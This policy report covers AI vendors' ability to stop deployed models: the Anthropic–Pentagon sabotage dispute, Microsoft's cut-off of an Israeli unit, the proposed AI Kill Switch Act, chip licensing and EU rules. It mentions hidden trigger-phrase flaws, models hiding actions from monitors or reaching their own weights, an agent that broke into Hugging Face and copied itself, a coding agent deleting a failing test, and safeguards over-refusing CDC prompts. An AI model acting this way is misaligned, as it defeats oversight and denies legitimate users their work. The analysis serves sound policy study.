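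According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic in fall 2025 to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance, because it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law hadn't caught up with AI surveillance.

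On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months while it moved to another supplier.

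Two laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier because of the risk of sabotage. Hegseth used both, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

### What officials were afraid of

The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the company's restrictions amounted to an "operational veto". Lin's first decision in the case, reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, also quotes concerns that Anthropic might secretly poison Claude's training data and that its "ability and necessity to continuously update" the product gave it an opportunity for sabotage.

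On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to "alter or even shut off" Claude before or during an operation, but in a second declaration a week later he discussed only the danger from updates. The government's lawyers later told Lin that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". (DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

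### What Anthropic could reach

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that there is "no back door or remote kill switch", drawing on a sworn account of the company's access by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public-sector business. Anthropic's staff can't log in to a military system to change or stop a running model, and they can't see what military users type.

Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for prompts, but the scores are telemetry that never reaches Anthropic, and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic also has no technical way to enforce its two restrictions, which exist only in the contract.

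A deployed model is a fixed copy that doesn't change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model and the military has to replace the old one. From the court filings, the process works like this:

1. Anthropic gives the new model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors.
2. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test the model's security. They also give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and with set baselines.
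3. If the model passes, the Pentagon approves it for use on classified systems that contractors operate.

When the Pentagon tests updates, as it did in June and November 2025, Anthropic answers questions but doesn't run the tests. Anthropic also needs a cloud provider's approval, and *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) identifies that provider as Amazon Web Services.

The filings suggest these answers to the main fears. The last row is an inference from how the military installs the model:

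| What Anthropic might try | Could it do this on a classified network? |
|---|---|
| Shut Claude down during an operation | No, it can't reach the running model |
| Secretly change a model already in use | No, the military's copy is fixed |
| Deliver a new model with a hidden flaw | Possibly, but the government would test it first |
| Stop supplying new models | Yes, but the old one would keep running |

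Anthropic might still be able to affect Claude after delivery through its engineers. Michael mentioned those with security clearances when he listed such possibilities in the second lawsuit. Anthropic replied that the engineers could get access only from the Pentagon and would work under its supervision. Those conditions make secret interference harder but don't rule it out, so the Pentagon would have to watch what the engineers did.

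None of this applies to the commercial version of Claude, which has safeguards that can intervene in real time. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using that version in 2025 when Claude refused some of its prompts. A public health agency can reasonably ask about dangerous diseases, but a safeguard Anthropic designed for the general public interfered with its work. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem.

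### What the judges decided

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. At the hearing two days earlier, the government's lawyer had admitted he knew of no evidence that Anthropic could update Claude without the Pentagon's consent. He said the department was doing an audit to find out. Lin (2026) made clear in her order that the Pentagon could still choose a different AI supplier.

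In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that Anthropic "undisputedly" had no access to Claude once it was running on a national security system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She permanently barred the measures.

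The government also weakened its own case that sabotage was a risk. It planned to keep using Claude for six months, and the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement on a contract.

The government won the other lawsuit, which concerned a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorized tasks, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

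That sentence is about how Anthropic might build Claude, which it could do without access to a running copy. At the May hearing, Katsas had worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The judges had a point about the limits of testing. If a model misbehaves on only one prompt in a million, testers who try 10,000 typical prompts have about a 1 percent chance of seeing the fault. Someone who hid a flaw could make it even rarer, for example by having it appear only after a particular phrase. Since the Pentagon can't rule out such a flaw by testing, it has to consider whether it trusts the company.

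But the same is true of every AI supplier. Lin pointed out that many technology companies could hide something in an update, and that Anthropic differed only in its public disagreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic argued that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the military's terms. That's a strong argument about Anthropic's motives in February, but we can't infer from it how a company would behave after years of worsening relations.

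The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. California has decided to review such federal labels itself rather than simply adopt them.

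### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

On August 6, 2025, the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so the company opened a review.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced on September 25 that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions belonging to one unit of the ministry, which cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI tools. Other Israeli contracts continued, including Microsoft's cybersecurity work.

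Microsoft could easily disable the subscriptions with a server-side switch, but finding out what the unit was doing was much harder. Smith said Microsoft doesn't read customers' content in this kind of investigation, so its reviewers looked only at the company's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. From these they could tell how much storage the ministry was using and which services it was paying for, but not whether the files contained phone calls, because a large archive might equally hold satellite images or backups.

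The *Guardian* had sources who knew what the files were. Smith thanked the newspaper for its reporting and acknowledged that some of its sources had information Microsoft couldn't get because of its own privacy promise.

Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its products that spring. In May it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza. It also said it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, which makes the finding weak because evidence could have been there.

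Microsoft acted seven weeks after the first article. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of its August story. If so, the unit lost Microsoft's tools in the shutdown but kept the data. It reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

Microsoft could have learned more by opening the files, but its promise not to do so protects hospitals, law firms and other governments as well as Unit 8200. If a vendor reads one customer's files because of a newspaper report, its other customers can't be sure what else would lead it to read theirs. More narrowly, an independent auditor could inspect the disputed accounts after a credible accusation and tell the vendor only whether the customer had broken a particular rule. The customer would have to agree to this before signing the contract, which an intelligence agency probably wouldn't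 do.

### What isolation protects, and what it costs

Anthropic and Microsoft had similar rules against mass surveillance, but very different powers to enforce them:

| | Claude on classified US networks | Microsoft's cloud for the Israeli unit |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the computers | The government's contractors | Microsoft |
| Can the vendor switch it off? | No | Yes |
| What the vendor can see | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Billing and use of services, but not content by its own policy |
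| How a fix arrives | The customer tests and installs a new model | The vendor changes its servers |

An air-gapped installation has no connection to outside networks, so the vendor can't control it remotely or receive telemetry from it. This protects the customer if the vendor changes its mind or makes a mistake like Cloudflare's December kill switch. It also means that an order like the one that took Fable offline in June 2026 would not affect an installed copy until the people running it complied.

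Isolation also prevents the vendor from making emergency repairs remotely. Suppose Anthropic discovers that a model can be tricked into revealing secret documents. It could add a safeguard to commercial Claude the same day. The safeguard might not reach a classified network until a new model passes testing, and the two updates that the Pentagon tested in 2025 were about five months apart. The Pentagon may have a faster process for emergencies, but the vendor can't force the Pentagon to use it.

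Until a repair arrives, the customer has to protect itself. It can run its own flag server inside the network, so its engineers can turn off one feature or return to an earlier model. The engineers also need to know about the fault, but the vendor can warn them by phone or in writing, without a connection to the network.

The vendor, meanwhile, can no longer see how people use its product. Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon was respecting the two restrictions in dispute and, like Microsoft, had to rely on what it heard from other people. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, talking to another software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

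The customer could give the vendor some information without opening its network. For example, a cleared official could send Anthropic a monthly count of crashes and high-risk prompts, without any of their text. That would help Anthropic find faults, but it would be much less useful for detecting deliberate misuse, because the customer would be reporting on itself.

### Should the vendor keep a switch?

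For a military customer, the main argument against a vendor's switch is that soldiers may be depending on the product when it stops. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute adds that a company shouldn't keep a "private veto" over lawful operations, because elected officials answer to the public for wars and companies don't. The argument is stronger against a shutdown in the middle of an operation than against a company that states its limits before signing and lets the customer go elsewhere, as Anthropic offered to do.

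The military can also benefit from a vendor's kill switch. The vendor may be the first to learn of a dangerous fault because it sees reports from many other customers. If a model that analyzes drone video starts mistaking ambulances for trucks, a quick remote shutdown could save lives. But the military can instead arrange for the vendor to warn it, then shut the model down itself.

A vendor wants control because its terms of use mean little if it can't enforce them. It also knows its product's weaknesses better than most buyers do, and may face lawsuits or lose staff if a customer uses the product to abuse people. But hackers may try to steal a kill switch, governments may demand that the vendor use it, and customers will suspect the vendor whenever something stops working. In court, Anthropic's best evidence was that it had no such switch.

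People who never signed the contract, such as the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded, can't cancel a subscription or sue over its terms, and a military is unlikely to tell them what it's doing. Microsoft's withdrawal gave them at least some protection. But a company could also withdraw from a justified operation because of its executives' politics or a threatened boycott, and voters couldn't remove those executives.

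One vendor's refusal also achieves less when others will take the work. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many suppliers who didn't raise such concerns. For limits that protect the public, a law that applies to every supplier would be more dependable than one company's switch.

### Contract terms that could divide control

A contract can give each side control over different decisions. It should specify what justifies a shutdown, what the vendor may turn off, and who has to approve it. For example, an unpaid bill shouldn't justify the same response as a model leaking secrets.

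Advance notice gives the customer time to find a replacement. Ninety days might be reasonable when the two sides disagree about price or future terms. But when the vendor suspects serious abuse, a long notice period lets the customer finish what it's doing and move the data elsewhere. A contract could allow immediate suspension for a short list of abuses, limit it to the accounts involved, and have an independent arbitrator review the decision within a few days. If soldiers are using the system, the parties could agree to keep it running until the current operation ends.

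Escrow protects a customer whose vendor goes out of business or withdraws. A third party holds a copy of the product and releases it to the customer under agreed conditions. For an AI model, the copy would need to include the weights, the software that runs them and instructions for installing both. The customer would also need enough suitable chips. Vendors will worry about theft of the weights. One safeguard is to give the customer an encrypted copy while the escrow company holds the key.

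Escrow is hardest to design for shutdowns over misuse. If the escrow company must hand over the key whenever service stops, a customer that breaks the rules gets the model back and the vendor's switch is useless. But the customer has little protection if the vendor can block the release just by alleging misuse. The arbitrator who reviews the suspension could also decide whether to release the key.

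On an isolated network, the customer already approves updates. A contract can make this safer by requiring the vendor to sign each model digitally, so the customer can check that the copy it installs is the one it tested. The customer should also keep the previous version for a rollback. For urgent security fixes, the contract could give the customer a deadline, such as three days, to install the fix or turn off the affected feature. The vendor couldn't force the customer to comply, but a customer that ignored the deadline would be responsible for any harm that followed.

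Exceptions to the vendor's rules need a procedure too. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that officials would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. A phone call might work for planning an intelligence project, but it's a poor arrangement once missiles have been launched. The two sides could agree on emergency exceptions in advance and review each use afterward. Anthropic proposed contract language giving up any veto over military operations.

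Finally, a vendor that can't disable its software remotely may still be able to end the customer's license to use it. A military buyer would want the right to keep running an installed model for a fixed period after the contract ends. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* criticizes the Pentagon for pursuing rights in AI systems through "threats and punitive measures". The Pentagon could instead negotiate those rights before it depends on a model. But even a careful contract binds only the two parties and can't override a government's legal power to order a shutdown.

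## American proposals for a mandatory AI kill switch

The Commerce Department used export rules to force Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 because Congress had never passed a law for shutting down dangerous AI models. AI companies don't have to build a kill switch either. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI complains that "no law guarantees" companies can shut down their most powerful models.

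On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it.

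### Which companies the bill covers

The bill applies to a company that runs an AI system and offers it to others, for example as a hosted service. It covers only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

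The revenue test could leave out a new model for months. Fable came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, the bill couldn't cover Fable before January 2027, however dangerous it was. If the test counts everything a company earns from its large models, the bill could have covered Fable from its first day. DHS could settle this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

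The incident that prompted the bill might also fall outside it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in one of OpenAI's own tests, with a model the company hadn't released, and that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". DHS could argue that the breach wasn't red-teaming, because the bill defines that as testing in a controlled environment and the breach reached another company's computers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that its test falls under that term.

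### What could lead to a shutdown order

DHS would act through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would have 90 days to write the main rule. Each company would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a duty to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut" AI models down. Under the bill itself, DHS would only have to consider requiring throttling, which means slowing a model or limiting its use, and other milder steps such as turning off one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. It's odd that these steps are optional, since they could spare customers a lot of disruption.

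The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom would have a veto. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these had occurred outside testing:

- Someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut down the model.
- The model did something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
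- The model hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- The model pursued a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only one of these requires harm, and the definition of loss of control is broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code arguably meets it, because the agent has pursued a goal nobody intended. The bill lists more serious examples, such as a model changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights, but they don't limit the definition. The main protection against overreaction is that an order must be "proportionate", and a company could argue in court that shutting down a whole model over a deleted test is disproportionate.

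The power applies only after an incident has happened, so a safeguard bypass that researchers find in testing, like the one behind the June order, probably wouldn't qualify. But the bill would leave Commerce's export powers in place, and the government could still try to use them in such a case.

### What companies would have to report and keep

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. That may be enough time to write a careful account, but DHS can't stop an emergency it hears about two weeks later. It would need earlier warning from the company, the victims or the press.

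The bill also sets no minimum level of monitoring. A company that searches hard for hidden behavior will have more incidents to report than one that barely looks, and each report could lead to an order. Companies that monitor well would therefore take on more legal risk, unless DHS or an outside inspector checked how well the others were monitoring.

After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, tell users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would verify this through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review. Keeping the weights allows investigators to study the model and the company to restore it if the order was a mistake.

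The duty to keep telemetry is harder to judge, because the bill doesn't define "telemetry" or say when the company may delete it. Users lose little privacy if the term covers only error counts and server logs. But if it includes conversations, an order about one account could make the company keep everyone's, including those it would normally delete after 30 days. DHS could avoid this by limiting the duty to the accounts involved and technical records from the servers. To check that a shutdown worked, DHS may need only the number of requests the model has answered since the order, which should be zero.

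Suspending a "pattern of use" could require more intrusive monitoring. If the pattern is a series of harmless-looking requests spread across many accounts, the company needs software that examines requests from all of them. The company would also have to be able to suspend users whom DHS considers likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. An emergency order could include such suspensions, but the bill gives a right to appeal only to the company, not to the suspended users.

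### Appeals and penalties

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order the Secretary had issued. The order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would be considered denied.

The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for the order. DHS would have to explain the order to Congress, but information that companies gave DHS would be exempt from public-records laws. The exemption would protect trade secrets and perhaps users' data, but make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a shutdown was justified.

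Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company just above the revenue threshold, 25 days of the higher fine would equal a year's revenue from the model. DHS would have to hold a hearing before imposing a fine, and a company could avoid a violation by fixing a minor fault within 30 days of discovering it.

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. He wanted Congress to pass the bill before newly elected members take their seats in January. If it doesn't, he will have to introduce it again.

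### California's plan and the other bills

Two years before Lieu's bill, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill with a "full shutdown" clause that would have required developers to be able to turn off certain models in an emergency. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, a decision Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*.

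Newsom revived the idea in an executive order on September 18, 2026, after that summer's AI security incidents. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order gave two state agencies until November 16 to recommend ways to require a kill switch, but did not create one itself. The agencies also had to suggest how to check companies' safety plans independently and how to make companies report more kinds of incident, including loss of control.

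California's recommendations, published on November 18, would let state officials order an immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, so a state order might cut off users far beyond the state.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's plan |
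|---|---|---|
| Who could order a shutdown | The Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
| Who would build the switch | The company | The company |
| What the company would report or keep | Incident reports within 15 days; weights and telemetry after an order | Reports on more kinds of incident, including loss of control |
| Who would check | DHS | Independent reviewers |
| Status | Bill in committee | Recommendations, not yet law |

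*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists placing California's reviewers inside the companies as one proposal under consideration. They could notice poor monitoring that an incident report would not reveal, but each reviewer with access to conversations would be one more person able to read them.

Congress could limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. An outline that one of the bill's sponsors published in November would instead let states keep stronger rules. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

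*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, includes two more measures in Congress in its list of kill-switch proposals: Senate bill S. 5417 and a House bill from Representative Thomas Kean Jr.

### Five places to stop an AI system

Feldgoise and colleagues explain that a shutdown can act on different parts of an AI system, and that the company that made the model may not control the part that matters. The table applies their approach to five levels, with some examples added from the bill and from existing products:

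| Level | Who can act | Narrow or broad action | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The vendor | Stop one session, or suspend a whole company | Which account is responsible |
| Model | The vendor and its cloud partners | Turn off one capability, or withdraw the model | Which model is at fault |
| Network | Internet and cloud providers | Block one address, or disconnect many | Which addresses the system uses |
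| Chip | The data center's operator | Disconnect one chip, or many | Which chips run the system |
| Data center | The operator or power company | Cut power to some machines, or the whole site | Where the system is and what else runs there |

The vendor of a commercial chatbot may be able to stop someone from using it to plan a cyberattack by suspending one account. That won't help if an agent has copied itself to rented computers elsewhere. Someone then has to find those computers, work out which company controls them, and persuade it to act.

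An order based on poor information can fail to stop the danger and still do a lot of damage. Suppose an agent is using 200 of the 10,000 chips in a data center. An operator who knows which chips they are can disconnect only those, but one who doesn't may have to shut off all 10,000, interrupting 9,800 unrelated chips. If the agent has already moved elsewhere, even shutting off the whole data center won't stop it.

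Some companies sell controls for the narrower levels. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft business, which can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. It blocks the credentials an agent needs to reach other systems, which would stop the agent from sending emails or changing files through those systems unless it had another way in.

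Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that American authorities couldn't cut the electricity to a rogue AI both quickly and legally. Officials would have to find the right data center, and backup power could keep it running, as it did in two recent events when data centers lost their grid connection. If a company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

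Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, is more optimistic about local shutdowns. "You literally unplug a cable," he says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, though he considers a worldwide shutdown almost impossible. These views are compatible, because an operator can stop its own machines much more easily than an official can force another operator to do so.

### Models that nobody can recall

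When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model without contacting the developer again. The developer can take down the download page, but it receives no telemetry from the copies and has no control channel to them, so it can't count them or turn them off.

The AI Kill Switch Act would cover some of these copies, because it applies to companies that run a large model as well as those that develop one. An American cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting a Chinese model could be covered. But if 100 companies each earned $20 million from the same model, none would meet the threshold, although together they would earn $2 billion.

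When updating the definitions, DHS would have to consider how developers make their weights available. If it applied the shutdown duty to developers who publish weights, they couldn't comply, because they can't shut down other people's copies. Such a rule would in effect prevent American companies from publishing their largest models. It wouldn't remove copies people already had or stop developers abroad from publishing theirs.

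A shutdown power could also widen the gap by giving businesses that fear losing a hosted model a reason to download one instead. A future order would not reach those businesses, so officials would have to act on the network or the hardware.

### Chips that need permission to run

An authority could in theory stop a downloaded model by disabling the chips running it. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would need an "operating license" to work. In another proposal that year, summarized on Slashdot, a regulator would periodically renew each chip's license. A chip with an expired or invalid license would slow down or stop.

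The chip could store a digitally signed license with an expiry date. Before that date, the chip would receive a renewal and check that the signature was genuine. The regulator could turn the chip off by not renewing the license. Disconnecting the chip from the internet wouldn't keep it running, because the license would still expire.

The weakness of this design is that a chip can't distinguish a refused renewal from a failed connection. Suppose each license lasts 24 hours and every chip renews hourly. A chip running a dangerous model could keep running for 23 to 24 hours after the regulator stopped renewing its license, and so could a hospital's chip after the licensing system failed. A shorter license would stop the dangerous model sooner, but it would also leave the hospital less time before its chip stopped.

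Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests requiring chips to receive a signal every minute to keep running. That would be fast enough for many emergencies, but an outage like Google Cloud's in June 2025 would stop every chip that depended on the licensing system. A safer design might combine a 30-day license with an urgent "stop" message. Connected chips would stop at once, and the others would stop when their licenses expired.

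Licenses could also create a new source of surveillance. To disable the right chips, the authority would need to know who owned them and probably where they were. If each chip had to request renewal of its license, each request would reveal that the chip was switched on and its network address. Requests every minute would create 525,600 records per chip a year, compared with 365 for daily requests. Some versions of the proposal also restrict what a chip may be used for. To enforce those restrictions, the chip or its operator would have to examine the work the chip was doing, which could expose far more than an address.

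The regulator could collect less data by publishing one signed list of disabled chips that every chip downloads. Each chip would check the list for its own number, so the regulator wouldn't need a separate request from each one. Chips could also download the list from other companies, which would hide their addresses from the regulator.

This wouldn't prevent abuse of the switch. The Slashdot summary warns that criminals might attack the licensing system, and a government could use it to disable a rival country's data centers or a critic's business. Foreign buyers would have a strong reason to choose chips without the switch. Most chips already in use would also lack it, so the switch would take years to reach most of the hardware that can run a downloaded model.

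### Who should decide?

Vermeer's point that companies have little incentive to use their own kill switches is one of the better arguments for a government switch. Shutting down a popular model costs money and helps competitors, so a company may wait too long even when it could act in minutes. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation calls Lieu's bill a "commonsense safeguard", and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has also raised the idea of mandatory kill switches.

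A legal duty to have a kill switch is fairly easy to defend for hosted models. Anthropic and its partners withdrew two models in one evening, though no law required them to prepare for it. A mandate would mainly make every large company build and test the same ability. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School says companies also need to decide in advance how they will respond when something goes wrong.

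Critics doubt that a switch would work when most needed. In the Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Bambauer and Nguyen imagine an AI that has locked its human controllers out of their own servers. A switch on those servers would be useless, although someone could still cut the network connection or the power. Wintermeier, in *Why calling for a ‘kill switch’ is the wrong way*, objects to the metaphor because it hides how AI models work. Klonick, in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), blames self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach for steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. Lieu's bill might not even cover that breach, which supports her point.

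The power to order a shutdown is harder to defend than the duty to build a switch. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off, or when that would be justified. Lieu's bill gives the decision to the Secretary, but it leaves the Secretary a wide choice of what to turn off, and its definition of loss of control could justify an order over a minor fault.

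The Secretary also answers to the president, as do the two officials the Secretary would have to consult. Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon that officials had punished the company for criticizing them in public. An official with similar motives could search a company's incident reports for an excuse to act. Early review by a judge would make that harder.

The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. The quotation in the headline of Hale (2026) suggests why: "You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". Britain could order a company to block British users, but it would struggle to stop a model running on American servers. An American order, however, can cut off British users without their government's agreement, as the June order did.

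## European law on updates, monitoring and consent

Lieu's bill sets no minimum level of monitoring. The European Union's AI Act does require companies to monitor some AI systems after release, and to correct or disable those that break the rules. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires automatic security updates. But an older European privacy law restricts what a vendor may store on someone's device or read from it, and the AI Act leaves that law unchanged. A company can therefore be legally required to monitor its product and still need the user's permission to collect the data.

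### Monitoring and stopping high-risk AI

The AI Act's main product rules cover "high-risk" systems. These include AI that helps make sensitive decisions, such as whom to hire or whether to grant a loan, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. A general chatbot or coding agent isn't normally high-risk, so most of the products described so far fall outside these rules unless someone builds them into a system for one of those uses.

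The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, to "actively and systematically" collect and analyze data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The data can come from deployers, the Act's word for organizations that use the system, or from other sources. For example, a bank could send the provider monthly error rates for a loan-scoring system, in which case the provider might not need telemetry from anyone's computer.

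If a provider has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and it must tell the deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 20*. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities. The article doesn't require a remote kill switch, but a provider with thousands of customers would find it hard to act "immediately" by asking each of them to uninstall the system.

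Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets the deployer's staff override the system's output or halt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system has to stop in a safe state, so software that sorts emergency calls, for example, should pass waiting calls to a person instead of freezing. This switch needs no telemetry and no help from the vendor. It is less useful against faults that staff can't see. If a hiring tool slightly underrates older applicants, for example, the bias might show up only in data from thousands of decisions.

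The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans systems that make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban can affect ordinary chatbots and image generators. A provider whose general-purpose tool could foreseeably produce such images needs reasonable safeguards, and has to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The amendment's introduction lists abuse detection among the possible safeguards, and says a provider running its system through a website could track misuse, but only in compliance with privacy law.

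### Automatic updates that users can refuse

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers connected hardware and software sold in the EU, including browsers, operating systems and phone apps. It also covers the manufacturer's servers when the product needs them for one of its functions. The Act would therefore cover an installed AI assistant and the servers that answer its requests, but generally not a chatbot that exists only as a website.

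Manufacturers have to be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates. Where automatic updates make sense, they must be on by default, and users must have an easy way to postpone them or turn them off. The Act makes an exception for products whose users wouldn't expect automatic updates, such as industrial equipment that an update could interrupt. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time.

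Under a separate monitoring requirement, the product has to record relevant internal activity, such as access to data or changes to it, and let the user opt out. The requirement doesn't mention sending the record to the manufacturer, so a log that stays on the user's computer might be enough. A coding agent could log the files it changed and the commands it ran, which would help a user investigate lost work without giving the vendor any telemetry.

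Since updates and monitoring have separate opt-outs, a user who refuses monitoring should still be able to receive security fixes. Manufacturers must also deliver security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. A vendor would struggle to meet these requirements if it sent a security fix only to people who shared telemetry, as Mozilla did with its first add-on repair in 2019. Claude Code's automatic updates continue when a user turns off telemetry, so its main route for security fixes doesn't have this problem.

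It's less clear whether a kill-switch flag counts as a security update. A flag can protect users from a vulnerable feature within minutes, but it doesn't repair the code. If regulators treated it as an update, the manufacturer would have to deliver it by default and, where feasible, separately from flags that introduce new features. Either way, the manufacturer must protect the product's commands and settings, which would include flags arriving over the control channel, from unauthorized changes.

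Breaking these requirements can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €600 million.

### When the duties begin

The two Acts take effect in stages:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Monitoring of high-risk AI, at least formally |
| September 11, 2026 | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
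| December 2, 2026 | The ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Stop buttons and corrective action for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| December 11, 2027 | Automatic security updates, activity records and their opt-outs |
| August 2, 2028 | Stop buttons and corrective action for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The rules on hiring and similar uses were due to start in August 2026. The EU delayed them by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

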